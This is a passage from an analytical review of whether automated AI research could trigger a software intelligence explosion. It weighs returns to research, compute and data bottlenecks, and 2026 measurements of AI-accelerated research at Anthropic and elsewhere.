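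With every input at its median, the loop adds little to these results. The initial eightfold jump, held steady for a year, would bring four years' worth of overall progress, and the equations give only slightly more. The pace rises by about a third over the first four or five months, then declines, because r starts at 1.2 and drops below one a sixth of the way to the ceiling.

The next table applies the same equations to other values of r, with the remaining inputs at their medians. With those inputs, the ceiling is 11 years of overall progress away, or 88 doublings of software.

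| r at the start | Overall progress in the first year | When the pace falls below the 2020 to 2024 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | about 1 year's worth | after about 4 months |
| 0.7 | about 1.8 years' worth | after about 10 months |
| 1.2 | a little over 4 years' worth | after about 20 months |
| 3.6 | almost all of the 11 years' worth | after 3 or 4 months, close to the ceiling |

At the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range for r, full automation produces a few months of rapid progress, equal in total to an ordinary year's, and then a slowdown. At the high end, software nearly reaches its ceiling within a few months. The evidence from computer vision and the other fields doesn't rule out either outcome. Every row also ends in a slowdown relative to recent years, largely because Davidson and Houlden assume that computing power stays constant, which they call a conservative assumption.

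Davidson and Houlden also make the important assumption that r falls in a straight line, which they acknowledge could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. If returns stayed good until software was close to its ceiling, the acceleration would last much longer. For the opposite view, they cite a 2025 article in which Erdil and Barnett doubted that an acceleration would last for more than one order of magnitude of progress in algorithms. Davidson and Houlden expect the explosion to continue for at least several orders of magnitude. On their median estimates, though, the pace peaks after just under two, so the two sides disagree less about when progress would start to slow than about how much more progress would follow.

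Davidson and Houlden were more confident in their broad conclusions than in their numbers. They thought that AI progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as in recent years and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a radically new approach to AI. The results were much the same when they assumed that AI's help grew gradually over five years before full automation, so that earlier systems used up some of the easy improvements.

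### Time to train the next system

At the median starting pace, software doubles about every 11 days. Training a leading model from scratch takes far longer, so a company could develop many better algorithms before it had a new model that used them. Some improvements, such as better prompts or more efficient ways of running a model, don't need a new training run, but many do.

A company can get around this by using part of its progress to shorten training. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train an equally capable model in half the time. Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that, without retraining, software has to double five times for each doubling in the pace of progress. With retraining, the training run must also take half as long, which would require a sixth doubling.

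In Moravec's equation this lowers the exponent from 1.2 to about 1.17, which is still above 1, so progress accelerates, but more slowly. When r is below one, progress slows, so the company has time for longer training runs, and progress then slows less sharply. When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their simulation, none of the four probabilities changed by more than about two percentage points.

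Retraining causes a larger delay if training runs are still long when the loop begins. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, also concluded that retraining would slow an acceleration without stopping it. But its spreadsheet model started with a training run of fixed length, while the simple theory assumes that runs are already short. With a first run of 30 days, the explosion took about twice as long as it would without retraining, and with a first run of 100 days, about three times as long. In the 100-day case, it lasted more than ten months unless the other inputs were very extreme.

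Shortening training runs also uses up some of the remaining room for efficiency gains. With a fixed stock of chips, cutting a 100-day run to one day without making the model less capable requires a hundredfold gain in training efficiency, which is two of the 6 to 16 orders of magnitude that Davidson and Houlden think remain.

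## 2025 and 2026: whether computing power and data become the limit

Davidson and Houlden allowed for a fixed supply of experimental compute by lowering r from 4 to 3. The main argument for a slowdown is that this correction is far too small. Researchers have to test a new training method to know whether it works, and tests use computing power. If a million AI researchers had to share chips that had previously served a thousand people, each would have a thousandth as much computing power for experiments. The number of experiments they could run would then limit progress, even if they had plenty of ideas.

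### How far thinking can replace experiments

Suppose that research effort, R, depends on labour, L, and experimental compute, E, which both start at 1:

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ determines how well one input makes up for a shortage of the other. If ρ is −1, labour and compute are complements, and the formula simplifies to 2/(1/L + 1/E). With E held at 1, R approaches 2 as L grows, so even unlimited labour only doubles research effort. If ρ is 0.5, the two inputs are substitutes, and a hundredfold increase in labour raises R about thirtyfold, to (½ × 10 + ½)².

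| ρ | R with 100 times the labour | R with 10,000 times the labour | R with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit |

When ρ is negative, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort, while each doubling of efficiency keeps getting harder. Near the ceiling, adding AI researchers barely increases research effort, so with β at 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last. When ρ is zero, there is no ceiling, but labour has to quadruple to double research effort, so progress accelerates only if r is above two. An r above one is enough for acceleration only when ρ is positive.

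Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that economists' estimates of ρ for labour and capital in the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15. Those values would cap research effort at between 2 and 100 times its starting level. The note quotes an Epoch AI article that used an estimate for American manufacturing, equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4, and concluded that an acceleration would end before software became ten times as efficient.

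Davidson, who wrote the note, doubts that studies of factories are a good guide. The ratio of labour to capital in these studies typically varies by a factor of about two, while full automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best. Firms also find it easier to replace one input with another when they have years to reorganise, and fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise in days.

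He concluded that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, mainly because lower values imply a top speed that he and the AI researchers he spoke to find implausibly low. This range is based on informed judgement rather than measurement, and it leaves the effect of extra labour very uncertain. Multiplying labour by 10,000 would multiply research effort by 15 if ρ is −0.2 and by 100 if ρ is 0.

### What the companies' spending shows

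AI companies' choices should contain some evidence about this. When computing power gets cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily replace staff with computing power will buy much more of it per employee, while a company that needs the two in fixed proportions will not. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how strong this response is. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above one and complements if it is below one.

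Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the wages, headcounts, chip prices and computing power of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data cover 2014 to 2024 but contain only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. In their first specification, the input to research is simply computing power, and they estimate σ at 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes.

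Their second specification assumes that useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest models. The input is then the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. This specification gives an estimate for σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, labour and experiments are perfect complements, and more researchers would add nothing without more experiments.

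The two answers differ because chips got much cheaper while the largest models grew even faster. The cost of a unit of computing power kept falling relative to a researcher's wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee, as they would if computing power could substitute for researchers. But the price of running a test on a model near the size of the largest one rose faster than wages.

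Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. As a result, the number of large experiments a company could run never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. A different way of calculating the price of compute lowered the first estimate from above one (2.58) to below one (0.89).

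The assumed third comes from a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI used similar reports, which gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research sum spread over several years. Epoch AI took this to mean that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024 alone. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates the two categories, so Epoch AI combined them into $5 billion and estimated the cost of the final training runs directly, which came to about a tenth of the total.

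A wrong ratio would not distort Whitfill and Wu's estimates if the ratio had stayed constant at each company, but there are no figures to show whether it did. The split of OpenAI's budget doesn't reveal σ, since a company might spend heavily on experiments because nothing can replace them or because computing power is a cheap replacement for staff. The split does show that a company could not relieve a shortage by cancelling its final runs, because the money freed would increase spending on the rest by only about a tenth.

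### A factor of three

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, show how much this correction matters. They assumed that ρ is zero, the case with no ceiling, but gave compute a weight of two-thirds instead of a half. They estimate that companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute, and in a competitive market that share would equal compute's contribution to research. With that weight, the returns to research fall to a third of their usual value if compute stops growing and only labour increases.

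Their figures for OpenAI since late 2022 imply an r of about 1 when labour and compute grow together, and about 0.3 when only labour grows. Their estimates for computer vision and other fields, which are based on counts of published papers, also fall below one after the same correction. Davidson and Houlden lowered their figure from 4 to 3. Dividing it by three instead would have given about 1.3. Their last two adjustments would then have reduced it to about 0.75 and, after subtracting 0.5, to about 0.25 instead of 1.2.

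If compute has a weight of two-thirds, losing 90% of it would cut research effort by 78%, and progress would slow by about 60% if λ is 0.6. The researchers whom Davidson and Houlden interviewed expected progress to slow by only about 40%. People's guesses about conditions they have never faced are weak evidence, but a share of spending is also weak evidence when a few companies dominate the market.

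Ho and Whitfill therefore want experiments. A company could give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measure how much each group achieves. Researchers could also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and measure how much of the improvement in software comes from better data. Random budgets would give a much more reliable estimate than 27 observations of companies that were changing many things at once, but they would cover only a modest range around today's ratio of researchers to chips. Testing whether algorithms still work at large scale needs a training run that few organisations can afford.

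### Getting more from each chip

Eth and Davidson noted that if better algorithms double efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and test twice as many models of a given capability. In the formula, L and E then both double, so R doubles whatever the value of ρ. The condition for acceleration is again that r exceeds one, even if labour and experiments are perfect complements.

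This reply works only if researchers can keep learning from test models of a fixed capability. If the test models have to keep up with the largest ones, the reply fails, because a better algorithm reduces the computing power needed for the test and for the final run by the same proportion. The company can build a better model, but it can't run more tests close to that model's size.

Davidson points out that such tests have already become scarcer, because the largest training runs have grown faster over the past decade than the world's supply of AI chips. Yet algorithmic progress has not obviously slowed. This is a good argument against treating researchers and computing power as perfect complements, where adding more of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. If they are weaker complements, though, the growing number of researchers might have made up for the scarcer tests. Some of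 the measured progress may also have come from the larger training runs themselves.

AI researchers could also use the chips better. They could choose experiments more carefully, a skill that people have begun to measure in AI systems, and stop failing ones early. They could also run smaller tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, a company can run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-size test. Researchers could also get more out of each chip. Denain and Wu assumed that pretraining uses 15 to 35% of a chip's theoretical speed, and experiments tend to use less because of failed jobs, debugging and idle time.

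Most of these are one-time gains. Perfect use of the chips would speed up pretraining by a factor of three to seven, with no further gain after that. A company that runs its tests at a thousandth of full size can run a thousand times as many, but to offset a continuing shortage it would have to keep shrinking the tests relative to its largest model. Progress could still accelerate a great deal before these gains ran out. Davidson put the chance at 10 to 40% that software alone would raise effective training compute by at least five orders of magnitude within a year, despite a shortage of computing power.

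### Algorithms that need large training runs

Small tests are of little use if the best algorithms show their advantage only in large training runs. To find out how common such algorithms are, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reconstruct a well-known estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had estimated that better algorithms made pretraining about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The 2024 paper allowed for algorithms whose advantage grows with scale but concluded that their contribution was negligible.

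Gundlach and colleagues took a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computing power it then needed to predict text equally well. All the improvements together, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, made training only 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7. Published estimates for other improvements, including better data, brought the total to about 76, far short of 22,000.

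They found much of the missing progress by comparing networks of different sizes. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold within the range of their experiments. If the trend continued up to the scale of the 2023 training runs, the advantage would have reached several hundredfold. Replacing an earlier rule with the Chinchilla law also helped more at larger scales. Including these two changes brought the reconstructed gain to 3,360-fold, and together they account for 88% of the doublings in that gain. The benefits of the other changes to the Transformer since 2017 hardly depend on scale.

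The figure is a very long extrapolation from experiments in which the largest network had 29 million parameters. LSTMs might also have done better with more careful tuning. The study covers only pretraining, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning, a major source of recent progress, depends on scale in the same way. But even if the result is only roughly right, it would change how to interpret the historical growth of algorithmic efficiency.

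Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple model, C = min(A, T) · T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing, because the training run is too small to benefit. If T then rises to 1,000, C rises to a million, a hundredfold gain from ten times the compute. Someone who attributes only a tenfold gain to compute will attribute the other tenfold to new algorithms, even though the algorithms didn't change. If T stays fixed, better algorithms can't raise C above T².

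Real measurements have the same problem. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage of a modern Transformer over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year as training runs get larger, while its advantage over a plainer Transformer stays at twofold, which would count as no progress. An outsider using the LSTM as the baseline could therefore measure exponential algorithmic progress at a company that had stopped inventing algorithms but kept enlarging its training runs.

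Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* used an earlier version of these results to estimate that, at a fixed scale of 10¹⁸ operations, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months between 2017 and 2025 instead of every seven. Davidson accepts that if progress is half as fast with training compute held constant, the estimate of r should halve too, which could "very plausibly" prevent a software intelligence explosion.

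Halving 1.2 would give 0.6 but would probably count part of the effect twice, because Davidson and Houlden had already lowered r from 3 to 1.7 to account for discoveries that larger machines made possible. They based that adjustment on evidence from image recognition, so the right correction for language models could be larger or smaller.

A more basic reply, which Cunningham and colleagues also give, is that researchers found algorithms suited to large training runs because training runs were growing. A company that expects ten times as much compute next year has good reason to look for methods that will work well at that scale. If its compute stopped growing, it would look for methods that work at its current scale, and past progress is a poor guide to how many it would find. This is a fair point, but many academics have always had little compute and every reason to look for such methods,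 and the gains at small scale have still been modest.

Scale dependence could even help an acceleration that started later. Forethought suggests that each increase in scale may open up new algorithms to discover. If a company automated its research after another thousandfold increase in training compute, it might have many such algorithms left to find, though nobody knows how many, even if its supply of chips stopped growing at that point.

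Small experiments can find some such algorithms more easily than others. The Transformer was already several times as efficient as the LSTM in tiny networks, so a small test would have shown that it was better, though not how much better it would be in large ones. The Chinchilla law and the rule it replaced give similar results in small runs and diverge only in larger ones, so an AI researcher limited to small runs could easily have missed the difference.

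### If the supply of chips grows more slowly

The arguments so far hold computing power constant, but its growth is more likely to slow gradually. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated how such a slowdown would affect METR's time horizon. They assumed that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. For algorithmic progress, they used the same equation as Erdil and colleagues but replaced labour with experimental compute.

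If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of efficiency settles at r times that rate, as it does with human researchers. Both sources of progress then depend on the growth of computing power. Because the time horizon and computing power both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues concluded that their growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of computing power would also halve that of the time horizon.

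They tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms stay much the same while the amount of training compute varies. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line, as the theory requires, but levelled off somewhat for the largest models. They call this evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive.

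The forecast is based on OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which the growth of computing power slows from about 2028. Models would then complete month-long tasks half of the time in 2033 instead of 2029. They would reach 80% reliability on such tasks seven years later than the old trend implied. The second delay is longer because more of the remaining progress would happen after the slowdown began. The proportional rule is more useful than the dates, because the dates assumed that the horizon would otherwise keep doubling every seven months, and it has since grown faster.

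The forecast assumes from the start that full automation wouldn't speed up progress, so it can't be evidence for that claim. Its equation leaves out labour, which means that a million extra researchers would change nothing, and automation would produce neither an initial jump nor a feedback loop. Whitfill and colleagues say so, and present the model as valid only until a software-driven acceleration begins, if one ever does. Taken literally, the assumption would also mean that AI companies were wasting the money they spend on researchers. The model is best read as the extreme case in which progress after full automation would hold steady if computing power kept growing at the same rate and slow down if it didn't.

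Computing power was still growing in 2026. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to it for the year, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* argues that the world would have to build computing capacity faster for this scaling to continue. Capital spending on AI was already approaching $1 trillion a year. Whether more capable AI could generate enough money to pay for its chips depends on its effect on the economy.

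### Better data or better algorithms

Most measures of algorithmic efficiency also count gains from better data, which is why Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls "algorithmic progress" something of a misnomer. If most past gains came from better data, and people supplied most of that data, AI systems doing research by themselves may achieve less than the historical record suggests.

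The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data explain most of what is called algorithmic progress. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model with nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but far better results. He attributes almost all the difference to data, because Qwen3's developers used more text and chose it to teach the skills that benchmarks measure. Companies also pay doctors and other experts to write out questions, answers and reasoning, and they build copies of popular websites for models to practise on. Millidge thinks the need for so much tailored material suggests that models still lack an essential ability to learn.

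He relied on experience in the field and admitted that he had no detailed evidence. As a test, he suggested training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same amount of compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a small-scale version with models and datasets from 2019 to 2025. They found that the improvement in data mattered most, but they warn against concluding that the work on models was unimportant.

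The result fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that changes to the Transformer since 2017 have added rather little. But small tests may exaggerate the value of better data. Forethought cites research in which filtering out low-quality text helped with a small amount of compute but hurt with a large amount. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that data contributed no more than about threefold, based on published comparisons rather than their own tests. They measured how well a model predicts text, which is a poor guide to the skills Millidge had in mind.

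In his 2026 Forethought article on data, Davidson accepts that better data may explain much of past progress. He also thinks a data shortage could delay full automation, because there are plenty of examples of code to learn from but few of good research judgement. But he doesn't think a shortage would stop progress from accelerating after that point. He considers the quantity of data the least of the problems, because better algorithms need less of it and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

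Data quality is a harder problem than quantity. So far, companies have improved their data by filtering out bad text and collecting experts' knowledge. Neither method can produce data much better than the best human work. Beyond that point, AI systems would have to produce better examples themselves, for instance by running longer searches and training on the results, as AlphaZero did. This takes computing power, so the supply of good data would depend partly on the supply of chips.

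AI systems that invented a replacement for the Transformer would also lose the advantage of having learned about it from millions of articles, tutorials and programs written by people. No such material would exist for the replacement, so they might be worse than people at using it until they had generated enough examples to learn from. Davidson calls this disadvantage the "paradigm tax".

He expects these obstacles to make an intelligence explosion take at most about twice as long. He argues that they wouldn't stop progress from accelerating, because they make each step harder by about the same proportion. For example, if three successive improvements would have taken 100, 90 and 81 days, and each takes 50% longer, they take 150, 135 and about 122 days, so progress still speeds up.

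That conclusion depends on the handicap staying the same. If it rose from 50% to 80% and then to 116%, successive improvements would take 150, 162 and 175 days, and progress would slow down. The handicap might well grow if answers become harder to check as they move further beyond what people can judge, though it might shrink if better systems learned from fewer examples, as Davidson expects. He notes that companies already buy data close to the best human level in many areas, and that the effect is probably small if software progress there hasn't slowed. That would be reassuring about progress up to the human level, but the difficulty he describes begins above it.

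## 2026: measurements of AI systems doing AI research

By 2026 AI systems were doing enough of the work at AI companies for outsiders to look for an effect on the pace of progress, and for researchers to test how far the systems could get alone. But people still chose most of the problems and judged most of the results, and no one has yet tested how an AI company would progress without them. The measurements are therefore only indirect evidence about full automation.

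### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks, from August to October, at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models for the work. The data included scores for unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to those models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

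METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's team was not unanimous, and METR would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Outsiders can see only one part of the evidence, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well.

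When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said the difference may be because Anthropic's figures for the earlier period are too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic also progressed fairly slowly for a time before late 2025, so some of the acceleration may be catching up.

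Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, raised the possibility of an acceleration earlier in the year, when a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, seemed to bring six months of progress in two. Todd also thought the result might be a fluke, or might come from an unusually large training run that Anthropic could not keep repeating. Both explanations now look weaker. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that adding newer unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

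METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, but the staff had no consensus. If AI caused 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation for the all-developer figure gives 1.3 times.

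Outsiders can't check the 80% because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster. METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague had reviewed that person's work.

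*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence against an early shortage of experimental compute, and METR had seen internal data that nobody else outside the company had. But the supporting analysis is redacted, and another year of partial automation might not multiply research labour enough to cause the severe shortage that full automation could bring.

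METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which Cotra (2026) summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. In the private version of the same risk report, it gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of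 the indicators in the private version.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed so far. The uncertainty range runs from 1.3 to 3, so we can't infer anything about the pace of research from the difference between 1.97 and 2.

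### Why a doubled pace is not yet a self-sustaining one

An acceleration is self-sustaining only if it continues without growth in outside inputs. METR measured an average speed over about a year, at a company that was still hiring and buying chips. That average doesn't show whether progress was still speeding up at the end of that period, or what would have happened if the company's budget had stopped growing.

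Under the equation that Erdil and colleagues used for research, a doubling in the pace of progress can fade. Suppose that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, and that the human workforce grows 2.5-fold a year, which makes algorithmic efficiency triple every year. AI then gives the effective workforce a one-time, permanent 3.2-fold increase. Progress immediately becomes twice as fast, because 3.2^0.6 is about 2. But research also starts to get harder twice as quickly, while the workforce grows no faster than before. Progress is therefore only 1.4 times its pre-AI pace after one year, and 1.2 times after two.

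Keeping up the doubled pace in this example would require the boost from AI to grow 2.5-fold every year, from 3.2 at the start to about 8 after one year and 20 after two. METR's result is therefore more interesting than a one-time jump would be, because if progress stayed at twice its old pace for a year, and AI was the main reason by the end, AI's contribution had probably been growing.

Even a lasting doubling in the pace of software progress wouldn't show that the returns to research are above one. When returns are lower, automation can still keep software progress well above its old pace while the supply of chips grows quickly. A lasting doubling at a company with a rapidly growing budget therefore fits either side's view of what happens on a fixed stock of chips.

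Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, used the doubled pace to estimate how large a boost researchers must be getting. Part of the progress comes from larger training runs, whose growth AI has not accelerated, so algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widened this range to 2 to 3 times because the overall speed-up is itself uncertain. Finding better algorithms takes computing power as well as labour. If the two matter about equally and only labour gets a boost, that boost has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra put the boost needed by the autumn at about tenfold, because several months of faster progress would have used up the easiest ideas.

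In informal polls on Slack in October, Anthropic's staff put the boost at about twelvefold on average. Cotra found the agreement surprisingly close, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The calculation is also sensitive to its assumptions. If labour had two-thirds of the weight instead of half, a boost of only about 3 to 5 times would be enough for algorithms to arrive 2 to 3 times as fast.

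### From faster coding to faster research

AI also speeds up a researcher's whole job less than it speeds up the tasks it helps with. Suppose a project takes one day of coding and one day of other work, such as deciding what to test and interpreting the results. If AI makes coding eight times as fast, the project takes a day and an eighth, so the researcher completes 78% more projects. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take a day, and output would only double. This limit disappears once AI does the other work too, so a modest gain from partial automation is weak evidence that full automation would also bring a modest gain.

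Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic elsewhere gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025. Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

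Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how producing eight times as much code would affect research if each line were as useful as before. If projects needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, researchers who used to spend half their time coding would have no reason to produce more than twice as much code, because they couldn't use the rest. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. Kwa assumed that AI sped up only coding and that researchers divided their time sensibly, then calculated the effect for different values of σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work.

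| σ | How much faster coding must have become | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The last column hardly changes. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will have moved most of their time away from coding, so producing eight times as much code would require coding to have become extremely fast. If it is a good substitute, a smaller speed-up is enough, because they now code nearly all day. The estimate is stable partly by luck, because σ has almost no effect on it when code output rises about 7.4-fold, which happens to be close to eight.

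Kwa's estimate is weakest in assuming that all lines of code are equally useful. AI probably speeds up the writing of unimportant code more than important code, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7 times. AI also tends to write longer code for the same job. An early-2025 trial suggests that the code might be 1.8 times as long, which would reduce the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the gain in output to about twofold. Researchers also write code they would not have bothered with before, such as a tool that Kwa says colleagues at METR built to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks.

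Some colleagues at METR disagreed with Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5 times, and their doubts seem reasonable. If AI-written code were twice as long as necessary, and half of what remained were nearly worthless, the amount of useful code would only double, and a researcher's output would rise by about 41%.

The gain shrinks again for the company as a whole, because experiments need computing power. Kwa cites an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that research speed scales roughly with labour to the power 0.55, times compute to the power 0.45. With compute fixed, researchers who are 2.83 times as productive would therefore speed up research 1.77-fold, and would need to be about 3.5 times as productive to double its pace. Todd reports that in the spring Greenblatt estimated that labour productivity had really risen only about 1.6-fold, which Todd thought would make overall AI progress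 about 1.2 times as fast.

Surveys of researchers have not settled how much AI speeds up their work. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. In METR's trial of early 2025, experienced open-source developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but METR (2026) found that many developers no longer wanted to take part in later trials if it meant working without AI, which probably made the measured gain too small.

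People also report larger gains in speed than in value. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Using the speed figure to estimate a company's research output would therefore give too high an estimate.

### Research with little human help

In other tests, AI systems work on a research problem on their own. This is closer to full automation than the work covered by surveys of AI-assisted researchers, although people still design the tests.

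Anthropic runs one of these measurements on each new model. Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The task has a precise goal and a quick test of success, and it doesn't require new ideas about what to pursue. Much of the work on kernels and training code is similar, but such work can reach a point where no further speedup is possible. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that already uses a chip perfectly.

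In another experiment, Anthropic had teams of Claude agents work on an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in around a week. The agents, which came up with their own hypotheses and shared their findings, closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

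This is a striking result for a problem nobody had already solved. But people chose the question and wrote the scoring rule, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. A company trying to build better models would have gained less from the agents' work than the 97% suggests.

Many people think that choosing what to try next is the part of research that humans will keep longest. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had made a bad choice, and asked models what they would have done instead. Another Claude model, which could see how each session had ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The increase over those five months is more informative than either figure. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the figures don't show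 that the model has better judgement than the researchers.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) made a fairer comparison in *TasteVal*, which tests how well models choose experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them while a fixed coding agent ran them, so differences in coding ability did not affect the result. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

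This result bears most directly on the argument that a shortage of compute for experiments would slow an automated laboratory. Using each experiment 2.3 times as well is like having 2.3 times as much experimental compute. If the advantage carried over to a company's own research, it would raise research effort by about 74%, using Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds on compute. The advantage would have to keep growing to offset a worsening shortage, and doublings every three months can't go on for long if there is a best possible choice of experiments.

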